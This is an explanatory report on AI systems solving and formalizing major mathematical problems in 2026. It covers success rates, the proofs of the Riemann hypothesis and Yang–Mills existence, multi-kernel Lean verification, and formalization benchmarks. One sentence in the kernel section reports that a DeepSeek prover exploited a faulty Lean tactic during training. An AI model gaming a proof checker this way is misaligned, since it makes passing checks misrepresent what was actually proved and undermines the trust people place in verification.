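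The average of three hours of computing per result excludes failed attempts. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours cost between $100 and $1,000. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost that much, the trial cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. The upper end is close to the cost per solution on FrontierMath Erdős.

Reports differ on the total. Quanta Magazine gave it as 377 in November, rather than 372. Out of 4,000, that changes the success rate only from 9.3% to 9.4%. The total depends much more on what counts as one problem. Fortnow lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, while Chen and colleagues counted 121 problems in that field.

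### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Trial | Attempted | Successes | Rate | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | Lean proof or disproof of one statement |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 2.9% | Lean proof or disproof for at most $300 |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% | Lean proof, new on manual review |
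| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% | Full or partial result, with or without Lean |
| Claude Opus 4.8, sequences | 492 | 147 | 30% | Lean proof or disproof for at most $50 |
| AlphaEvolve | 67 | 23 | 34% | Improvement on the best known example |

AlphaEvolve, the oldest system in the table, has the highest success rate, but differences in what counts as a success explain much of its lead. OpenAI's rate falls from 9.3% to 5.9% if only full solutions count, and to 3.9% if only results with a complete Lean proof count.

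Requiring proofs in Lean can also cause a trial to miss a success. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but Burnham reports that the formal version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalized in Lean.

The choice of problems matters at least as much. OpenAI's 9.3% and the 8.9% on sequences are nearly equal, but Gemini had filtered out famous problems from the sequence set, while Leech and colleagues describe OpenAI's 4,000 problems as major. They add that the OpenAI results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. That ranking may be unreliable, but nobody would claim that the 44 sequence conjectures include problems of such importance. OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement, so even one company's figure can vary widely between trials.

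Chance also affects the results of the smaller trials. Two successes out of 68 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 10%, so the two Erdős trials wouldn't show which system was better even if their problems had been equally hard.

A low success rate also matters less when a failed attempt uses only computing time. A mathematician who spent two years on each problem and solved 9% of them would wait about 22 years on average for a success, but OpenAI's model could fail on more than 3,600 problems and still produce hundreds of results.

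## Four famous problems and how their proofs were checked

Four of the problems that AI solved in 2026 are famous: the unit distance problem, the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem. Generations of mathematicians have worked on them, but a success rate counts each one the same as an obscure conjecture about a sequence. These cases show how hard a problem AI can solve and how mathematicians come to accept a proof that none of them wrote, but not how often AI succeeds.

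### Unit distances in the plane

If you draw n points on a sheet of paper, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n. A grid with spacing 1/5 gives about 6n, because each point away from the edge has 12 others exactly one unit away, four along the grid lines and eight reached by going 3/5 in one direction and 4/5 in the other. Erdős showed in 1946 that well-chosen grids can raise the number of pairs per point without limit, though extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

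An OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026. It showed that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+ε) unit distances. The proof is 18 pages long, short enough for a specialist to work through without a computer, unlike its Lean version, which has 1.2 million lines. By August, Bloom counted the problem among the few famous ones that AI had solved.

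### Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have calculated with it for decades, but its central formula involves an average over infinitely many possible configurations of a field. In four dimensions (three of space and one of time), nobody had proved that this average has a definite meaning. A standard approach is to replace space and time with a grid of points, where the average is an ordinary calculation, and then try to show that the results converge as the grid gets finer.

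On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the theory is well defined when it includes only the force carriers (covered in Kagan-Kans 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). This result is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. It was still open in late November.

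A committee of five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November, at most five weeks after its release. A kernel could not have done all of the committee's work, because only someone who knows the subject can judge whether the formal statement captures what physicists mean by a quantum field theory.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work on which the proof rests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). First Proof's referees had found the same fault in much smaller results. Missing credit, which no kernel checks for, doesn't make the theorem less certain, but it affects how much of the achievement belongs to AI. If people had already built most of the argument, the proof is better evidence that AI can finish a long project than that it can start one.

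### The Riemann hypothesis and its weaker form

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a simple formula estimates how many there are up to any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far off the estimate can be. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that no stronger general limit is possible.

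The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros lie in the vertical strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. Riemann hypothesized that these zeros all have real part exactly 1/2, which puts them on the centre line of the strip. A zero off that line would mean larger irregularities among the primes.

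In August 2026 Scientific American judged the Riemann hypothesis no closer to a solution, even though Claude had just proved a new result on a related question. According to Anthropic, Claude found that result while working on a request about the hypothesis itself, which it was unable to prove. Companies have reported few such failures on famous problems.

OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. It shows that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the proof therefore rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues explain that mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a sliver that gets narrower and narrower.

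The full Riemann hypothesis gives a much tighter bound than the October result on the error in estimating how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error in estimating that count to about 10²¹, and the full hypothesis limits it to about 10¹².

The weaker result was still a surprise. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined a proof of it that didn't also prove the full hypothesis. The proof came with a Lean version. Its statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so a mistranslation is unlikely. Quanta Magazine reports that the release also contained a second, different proof.

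Experts still thought the full hypothesis was far off. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Terence Tao said on a podcast that October, five weeks before the proof appeared, that AI couldn't touch the hypothesis, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

### Alpöge's work with Claude

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had helped examine Claude's August result and had hoped to work on the Riemann hypothesis since student days. In the four-page announcement, Alpöge dates the first step of the proof to October 6, the day of OpenAI's release, and the last to a Sunday night in mid-November, just under six weeks later. Alpöge and Claude exchanged ideas throughout, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

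They started from a version of the hypothesis that mathematicians had proved long before, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof of it, due to Sergei Stepanov, has to show that an equation doesn't have too many solutions:

1. Construct a new polynomial that equals zero at every solution of the equation.
2. Arrange for each of those zeros to be a repeated one, in the way that x³ has a triple zero at 0. Call the number of repetitions m.
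3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions. If the equation has N solutions, then mN ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

A larger m gives a stronger limit on N. But mathematicians usually show that a zero is repeated by differentiating the polynomial, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so the argument had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes.

Alpöge had found two ideas that together imitated repeated zeros in a simplified problem, and guided Claude towards a realistic setting that resembled it. In that setting, they used *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift has the effect of one more repetition. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for studying the primes up to X, or about 1,000 lifts in a row for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this detail alone to astonish other mathematicians.

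By Alpöge's account, the person chose the direction and Claude supplied most of the technique towards the end, including in areas of mathematics that Alpöge admits to knowing poorly. This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline. Still, Alpöge had no obvious reason to understate the human contribution. The case is good evidence that AI can do work of the highest level with expert guidance, but it doesn't show that Claude would have found the proof alone.

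Zador compares the method to that of the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than a person can. The comparison fits the size of the argument. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) observed that the argument seems to use the full power of two of the most developed areas of modern number theory. The comparison fits less well with how the argument was found, because Alpöge narrowed the search by analogy with a known proof. Zador is not a mathematician, and he acknowledges that a program generated the analysis behind the comparison.

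### A proof without a paper

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17.5 million lines, without a paper. The code also proves the *generalized* Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Claude had also produced a version in ordinary language, which Alpöge thought unfit to publish. It was more than 250,000 pages long, and its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than 1/2 must be either more or less than 1/2.

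The lack of a paper made one part of the checking simpler. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that a written proof and its Lean version can differ, as Bastounis and colleagues found with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. This proof existed only in Lean, so readers had to judge only whether the theorem was stated correctly there.

They could do that quickly because the statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had added it long before anyone had a proof, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. It also excludes s = 1, where the function has no finite value but Lean has to assign one. A number theorist can read this in a minute, but the comparable statement for Yang–Mills theory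 needs far more definitions.

Eight days earlier, Xena had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the original? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Does it exploit a fault in the kernel? Once readers had settled the first, computers could answer the rest. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records four checks that the number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran at the University of Waterloo:

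1. *A full compile.* Lean had to build every file from its source, so a missing file or a broken step would have produced an error. All 175,187 files compiled.
2. *A list of axioms.* The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden `sorry`.
3. *A kernel replay.* In case some result had slipped past the kernel, Rubinstein sent the compiled contents of every file through it again, and it accepted them all.
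4. *An independent kernel.* The separately written program nanoda went through the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend, and found no errors.

None of the four compares the theorem with Mathlib's statement, although Rubinstein printed the theorems for readers to inspect. Other volunteers made that comparison with the program comparator and again with a feature of the checker con-leche, and the statements matched both times.

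Rubinstein's checks finished on November 21, later than those of Andrew Sutherland of MIT. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists a full compile, a kernel replay and acceptance by nanoda, all on the day of the announcement. Nanoda took 28 minutes on a large machine. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published early the next afternoon. By then dozens of people had compiled the code.

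Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a Claude model helped to check a proof that Claude had written. This matters much less than it would if they had relied on Claude's opinion, because the kernels determined whether the proof passed. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks without Claude.

Another proof of the same hypothesis appeared that day. According to Torres, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months without settling whether it was correct. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Computers took about a day to settle whether the 17.5 million lines of the other proof were correct.

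### Why volunteers used several kernels

If nobody has read a proof, confidence in it depends entirely on the programs that check it. If a false proof had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past each of three kernels, and their faults were unrelated, its chance of getting past all three would be one in a billion. That chance would be much higher if the faults were related. All the kernels implement Lean's logic, so a flaw in the logic would affect every one of them. Programmers who work from the same description of the logic can also misread it in the same way.

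Joachim Breitner of Lean FRO tried to deal with both dangers after the kernel bugs of July 2026. The first attempt, described in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026), was a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory, a simpler and better-understood system. The extra record-keeping made it too slow for practical use. The later checker, con-leche, is the kernel that comes with a proof of its own consistency, so it doesn't have to justify each step as it goes. It checked the whole Riemann proof in just over three minutes.

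A correct program can still go wrong if the software that compiles or runs it is faulty. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the two versions match. De Moura argues that the same fault is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers, so a proof that passes both versions is well protected against such faults.

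The copies of both checkers that came with Lean didn't support one kind of definition in the Riemann proof and returned no verdict, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche. Another kernel, lean4lean, didn't finish checking five files until Sutherland let it run for longer. Neither problem indicated an error in the proof.

The checks still partly depend on each other. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable, and Claude wrote both that proof and the Riemann proof. But if the Riemann proof were wrong, the official kernel, con-leche, nanoda and lean4lean would all have missed the mistake. As in the cases Paulson knew of, the additional kernels caught nothing that the first had let through, since every one that gave a verdict accepted the proof. They did provide a quick answer to anyone who suspected another kernel bug.

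Breitner had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. The DeepSeek prover that exploited a faulty tactic during training seems to be a counterexample, although that fault was outside the kernel. Either way, a single kernel would have been a weak basis for accepting the most famous theorem in mathematics.

### From 17.5 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge had predicted that others would soon simplify the argument. Volunteers began by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use. Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that one project had removed about a fifth of the lines by November 26. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that another project found it could cut only about 8%, and that its shortened version never compiled. Very little of the code was unused, so making the proof much shorter required different ways to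 prove the same results.

On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a complete rewrite in two editions. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code plus explanatory comments, and the compact one has about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 the length of the original. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary computer with 12 processor cores can build the new version in one to two hours.

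Rubinstein repeated the checks on the compact edition, which proves exactly the same theorems, and by November 26 all six kernels in Lean's strictest test had accepted it. When someone rewrites a long paper, referees have to reread it in case the changes introduced a mistake. Because the proof was formal, Sernau's group could replace almost everything in it, even though nobody fully understood it, and computers could confirm within a day that the result still held.

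It is unclear how much further the proof can shrink. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, found that the readable edition had stayed at about 480,000 lines, including comments, for two days despite more than 2,000 accepted changes. Dehaye concluded that small edits would no longer shorten it and that a larger mathematical idea was needed. That may be right, but two days is a very short period to judge from.

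Shortening the code also doesn't turn it into an explanation. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to just under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, if each line takes up as much space as in Claude's 250,000-page version. The true figure could well be higher, because compact code usually fits more into a line.

Rubinstein has tried to explain the proof more directly. Within two days of the announcement, he had used AI models from three companies to write a 265-page guide to the case of the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements, but proves none of them outright. The guide gives readers the plan of the argument, but they still have to rely on Lean for the truth of some of its parts.

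Tao ranked the proof as the least "digested" of three results that Alpöge and others announced that day. The other two, on the equations of fluid flow, at least came with papers. He expected that the Riemann proof would take some time to understand, but thought it helped that people could ask a human author about it. Alpöge can explain the original analogy, though probably not all of what Claude added.

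### Invariant subspaces in five pages

The invariant subspace problem led to the opposite kind of proof. An *operator* is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector and respects addition and scaling. An *invariant subspace* is a smaller space inside the first that the operator never moves vectors out of. For example, rotating ordinary space about a vertical axis keeps horizontal vectors horizontal, so the horizontal plane is invariant.

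In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every operator has an invariant subspace besides the whole space and the zero vector. The problem is whether this is still true in a *Hilbert space* with infinitely many dimensions. Its vectors can be infinite lists of numbers whose squared absolute values have a finite sum. Many operators on such lists clearly have an invariant subspace. For example, the operator that moves every entry one place to the right and puts a zero at the front turns any list that starts with zero into another such list, so the lists that start with zero form an invariant subspace.

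Anthropic announced on December 2, 2026 that the general answer is no. Its five-page paper, signed by Claude, constructs an operator that has no such subspace and is *bounded*, meaning that it can't stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor. From any nonzero vector, you can get as close as you like to every vector in the space by applying this operator repeatedly and combining the results. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers.

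| Problem | Result | Form of the proof | Who or what checked it | From announcement to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Conjecture false | 18 pages, and 1.2 million lines of Lean | Lean, with a paper that specialists could read | Three months at most |
| Yang–Mills, existence | Theory well defined | Computer-checked proof | Proof checker, then a committee of five | Five weeks at most |
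| Riemann hypothesis | True | 17.5 million lines of Lean, no paper | Several kernels, run by volunteers | About a day |
| Invariant subspaces | Answer is no | Five pages, with a formal version | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers | Checked before the announcement |

The longest proof in the table was the quickest to be accepted outside the company that produced it. Speed depended less on length than on how easily people could agree on the statement and how much they wanted to know besides whether the theorem was true. The Yang–Mills committee had to judge definitions and credit, which takes people weeks. Mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read in full.

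An expert in operators can follow all five pages of the invariant subspace paper, see which step makes the construction work, and try to change it to answer related questions. The Riemann proof is already useful, because many theorems in number theory that assumed the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions no longer need that assumption, but it can't yet be studied in the same way. Alpöge expects the method to extend to an even broader family of functions, but so far anyone else who wants to try this has to work through the Lean code or ask an AI system to do it.

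## What it takes to formalize mathematics

Volunteers could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day because Claude had written it in Lean. Most mathematics exists only in prose, and somebody has to formalize it before a kernel can check it. For a major theorem, this used to take experts years. An AI system can now sometimes do it in days. But formalization involves several kinds of work, and AI has reduced the effort for some much more than for others.

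### The hand-made projects

*Theory-Level Autoformalization* lists how long some well-known early projects took. Georges Gonthier spent five years, starting in 2000, formally proving that four colours are enough to colour any map. When Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, the referees could not be completely certain it was right. He began to formalize it in 2003, and the project took 11 years.

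The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in 2020, when Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked for a formal proof of a theorem because he was not fully sure of the written one. Johan Commelin and a group of volunteers completed the formal proof in Lean in about a year and a half.

According to Yang-Hui He, most mathematicians thought such projects did not concern them until 2019. That year, Kevin Buzzard, Commelin and Patrick Massot formalized *perfectoid spaces*, the objects for which Scholze won the medal. Lean could evidently express current research as well as textbook material.

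### Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest way to pack equal balls in eight-dimensional space is to centre them on the points of the E₈ lattice. The balls then fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown earlier that any function with certain properties gives an upper bound on the density of every packing. Viazovska constructed such a function whose bound equals the density of the E₈ packing, so no packing can be denser.

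Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan began to formalize this proof in March 2024. According to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), the team had a detailed plan and about 20,000 lines of Lean when Gauss, an AI system from the start-up Math, Inc., took over. Gauss finished the main theorem in five days in February 2026. It brought the total to about 80,000 lines, which a later pass cut to 60,000.

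Gauss worked from the team's definitions and plan, so it would probably have needed more than five days on its own. Viazovska's related theorem in 24 dimensions is a better test of what it can do alone. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that Gauss received only the paper and turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. Lichtman, also of Math, Inc., dates this to the week after the eight-dimensional proof in the talk *Scaling up autoformalization* (2026).

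Hariharan's team had not expected anyone to finish its project and had planned to make part of the formalization an undergraduate's thesis. Poiroux conceded that, in the excitement, the company had not fully considered the consequences.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Buzzard, of Imperial College London, has £1 million from a British research council to work on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for five years from October 2024. The goal for that period is to reduce the theorem to results mathematicians already knew in the 1980s, not to prove those results as well.

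Claude wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean between August 7 and August 17, 2026. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents produced 13 million lines of Lean and proved the 29,500 intermediate theorems the proof depends on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal.

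The proof follows the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in 1995. In outline:

1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for positive whole numbers a, b and c and a prime p of at least 17. (Earlier formal proofs cover the smaller exponents.) These numbers define an elliptic curve, the *Frey curve*.
2. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that a certain system of symmetries attached to the curve does not split into simpler parts.
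3. Wiles and Taylor's argument shows that the curve is *modular*, which means that it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form.
4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then leads to a modular form of an especially simple type. No such form exists, so a, b and c don't exist either.

Each step rests on long papers, and Mathlib lacked many of the objects in them. Claude's first attempts failed after some early progress. *Prove2Me* (2026), from DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory that built the remedy, explains that the agents soon lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work.

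Prove2Me is a platform where all agents share one graph of theorem statements. Agents split hard theorems into lemmas, and the platform marks a theorem as proved once every lemma beneath it has a proof.

The platform also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so Lean can check a new proof without recompiling the proofs of the results it cites. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, which helps agents find existing results.

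With the graph in place, the agents often finished much sooner than they had predicted. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, but they completed it that evening.

Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so its "proved" mark does not verify the whole argument. Two lemmas could, in principle, rely on each other. Anthropic therefore recompiled everything outside the platform as a single Lean project and ran both comparator and nanoda on it. Buzzard also ran comparator, and reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that, on a machine with 96 cores, the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Anthropic reports that a full build takes just under six hours.

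### What Buzzard still has to do

Claude's proof goes further than Buzzard had promised, because it assumes nothing beyond Lean's axioms. But Buzzard had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create an interactive document for exploring a modern proof of the theorem. Claude did neither, and its proof follows the argument of the 1990s, whereas Buzzard is formalizing a newer one.

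Buzzard thinks Claude's work contributes essentially nothing to mathematics itself, since number theorists were already sure of the theorem. It matters because it shows that AI can formalize thousands of pages of research in under two weeks. Buzzard expects such systems to make refereeing much less painful and to flag published arguments that are incomplete. Some papers rely on facts "known to the experts", and a formal proof would show exactly which facts those are.

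The 11 days also exclude a lot of earlier human work. Claude built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier formal proof of a special case. Anthropic reports that the agents generated about six billion tokens (words or parts of words) but gives no price, and Buzzard wonders whether the proof cost more than £1 million.

Smaller projects can be much cheaper. In three days, Anthropic researchers used agents on three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

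### Where the effort goes

| Theorem | Finished | Time taken | Who wrote the formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | 11 years | People |
| Liquid tensor experiment | 2022 | 1.5 years | People |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | February 2026 | Two years, then five days | People, then Gauss |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | Early 2026 | About a week | Gauss |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | 11 days | Claude, partly from human-written files |

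These times measure how long it took to produce a proof that a kernel accepts. A formalization that other mathematicians can trust and use involves four kinds of work, which AI has reduced unequally: defining the objects in the theorem, writing the proof, confirming that the formal statement has the intended meaning, and making the code short and general enough to reuse.

### Missing definitions

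Stating a theorem in Lean requires Lean definitions of everything the theorem mentions. In August 2026, Xena's *The Annals Challenge* introduced Lean statements of 50 recent theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. To write these statements, Buzzard's team had to create many new definitions, which are now in Mathlib.

The set covers only about 20% of the papers the journal has published since 2020. Buzzard thinks that getting close to 100% will be very hard, because many of the other papers concern objects that take a great deal of work to define, such as the Fukaya category of a geometric space. The project's funder, Renaissance Philanthropy, says in *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* that the project aims for hundreds of statements.

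Even a short formal statement can depend on many definitions. Lean's *A counterexample to the periodic tiling conjecture* gives one of the 50, a theorem by Rachel Greenfeld and Tao about a shape that can tile a space, but never in a repeating pattern. The statement takes only a few lines because a single term, defined elsewhere, stands for the whole idea of a tiling that never repeats. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting results on top of Mathlib.

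AI can now write such code quickly. For the Fermat proof, Claude built many objects that Mathlib lacked, including modular curves and several structures associated with them. But a kernel accepts any well-formed definition, even if it describes the wrong object. People still have to decide which definition will be most useful and check that it is correct.

### Writing the proof

AI has reduced this part of the work the most. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, mostly university courses. Experts had already stated the theorems in Lean. Each model had a budget of up to $200 per task to prove them, and had to supply any missing definitions and lemmas. GPT-6 Astra completed 281 tasks (82%), and Claude Opus 5 completed 211 (62%), the second-highest total. Fifty-nine tasks were not completed by any model.

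Building the missing theory was usually the hard part. Supporting definitions and lemmas made up 94% of the proof code in GPT-6 Astra's successful solutions. The more code it wrote for a task, the fewer other models tended to be able to complete that task, while the field of mathematics made little difference.

Extra attempts barely helped. Arnal and colleagues had two of the models try 72 of the tasks three times each, and each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them. Repeated attempts work well when a problem needs one lucky idea, but these tasks probably depend more on steady work over thousands of lines.

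The models relied heavily on feedback from Lean. When they couldn't run Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol completed four of the 72 tasks instead of 43 or 44, and Gemini 3.7 Flash completed one instead of at least 36. Access to the textbook's written proofs made little difference. Claude Opus 5 completed 204 of the 341 tasks with the text and 200 without it. The models presumably know this material already, so a written proof may matter much more when the result is new.

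*SorryDB* (2026) draws its tests from unfinished proofs in active Lean projects, which makes them closer to what people who formalize mathematics need. It regularly adds new tests, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. The paper found that AI agents are effective but still have limitations compared with traditional methods.

Some mathematicians now formalize their own papers this way. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, links to instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can follow. In the introduction to the post, Buzzard doubts that people in 2024 would have believed such a description of 2026. Prove2Me's home page, *Scaling Math Formalization*, lists 128 projects based on papers and textbooks, 101 of them complete.

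### Confirming that the statement is right

*Statement fidelity* means that a formal statement has the same meaning as the original. Lean's conventions make mistakes easy, since subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero and division by zero gives zero.

Consider two false claims:

- Some natural number x satisfies x − 3 = 2x. (The only solution is x = −3, which is not a natural number.)
- There are two different natural numbers a and b for which 1/a + 1/b = 1. (The only solution is 1/2 + 1/2, where a and b are equal.)

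Careless translations of both are provable:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem claim_one : ∃ x : ℕ, x - 3 = 2 * x :=
  ⟨0, by norm_num⟩

theorem claim_two : ∃ a b : ℕ, a ≠ b ∧ (1 : ℚ) / a + 1 / b = 1 :=
  ⟨1, 0, by norm_num⟩
```

The symbol `∃` means "there exists", and `ℚ` makes Lean calculate with fractions. The first proof uses x = 0, which works because Lean evaluates both 0 − 3 and 2 × 0 as 0. The second uses a = 1 and b = 0. Since 1/0 is 0 in Lean, the sum is 1 + 0 = 1. The kernel is right to accept these proofs because the formal statements are true, but those statements don't express the original claims.

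Both mistakes are easy to fix. Rewriting the first equation as x = 2x + 3 removes the subtraction, and the second statement needs the conditions a > 0 and b > 0. The corrected statements are false, so no proof of them will pass.

Comparator would not catch either mistake, because it takes the trusted statement as given. It does prevent that statement from changing while an AI system works on the proof. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a change can happen by accident in a long project, when a repair that seems successful moves the formal proof away from the intended theorem.

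Someone therefore has to make sure that the trusted statement is right. For AutoformBench, experts with at least doctoral-level training wrote the statements. A second expert reviewed each one, and the researchers then checked them again with the help of AI models.

The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was easy to check because it fits on one line and Mathlib already had its own version. Anthropic proved Mathlib's version from Claude's theorem, so mistakes in Claude's intermediate definitions can't weaken the result. The agents also reviewed one another's lemmas. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma based on a general argument, and another found a counterexample by computing a case. The mistake could have wasted time but couldn't have led to a false theorem.

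Checking a theorem's statement takes much longer when it depends on many new definitions. The company Axiom recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against some kinds of mistake. If a faulty definition left a group off the list, the statement would be false and no proof could pass. But a definition that let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker and still provable, so someone still needs to read the definitions.

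Lean code can also mislead readers when it proves something other than a paper's main result. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 (13%) whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

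Researchers are trying to automate fidelity checks. These checks must compare the meaning of two statements, one of which is usually in ordinary language. Testing whether two formal statements imply each other isn't enough, because any two proved theorems do. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) aims to make automatic comparisons of meaning reliable. *FaithformBench* (2026) provides over 100,000 machine translations of individual reasoning steps, some of which its creators had altered, for training and testing translation models.

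*MathForm* (2026) shows that compiling is weak evidence that a formal statement matches the original. When one small translation model formalized a set of combinatorics problems, 95% of its statements compiled, but only 16% passed a check for consistency with the original. Leading general models are probably much better at this, but they also face harder statements. AI can draft a statement and point out likely mistakes, but a person who knows the subject still has to make the final judgment.

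### Making the code short and general

A library needs theorems that are useful beyond the proof they came from. A theorem that 6m is even for every whole number m does not help someone who needs the same fact about 10m, so Mathlib's contributors try to prove the general version once and delete the special cases.

In an assessment published by Anthropic, Claude concluded that its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical entry rules. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of a statement in another file, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The proof includes the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and Wiles only in the restricted versions it needs, so mathematicians can't cite them as the general results.

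Formal code also needs upkeep, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing. When Anthropic moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed, and 19% needed individual repairs. Someone will have to repeat this for later versions, or the proof will gradually stop working with new code.

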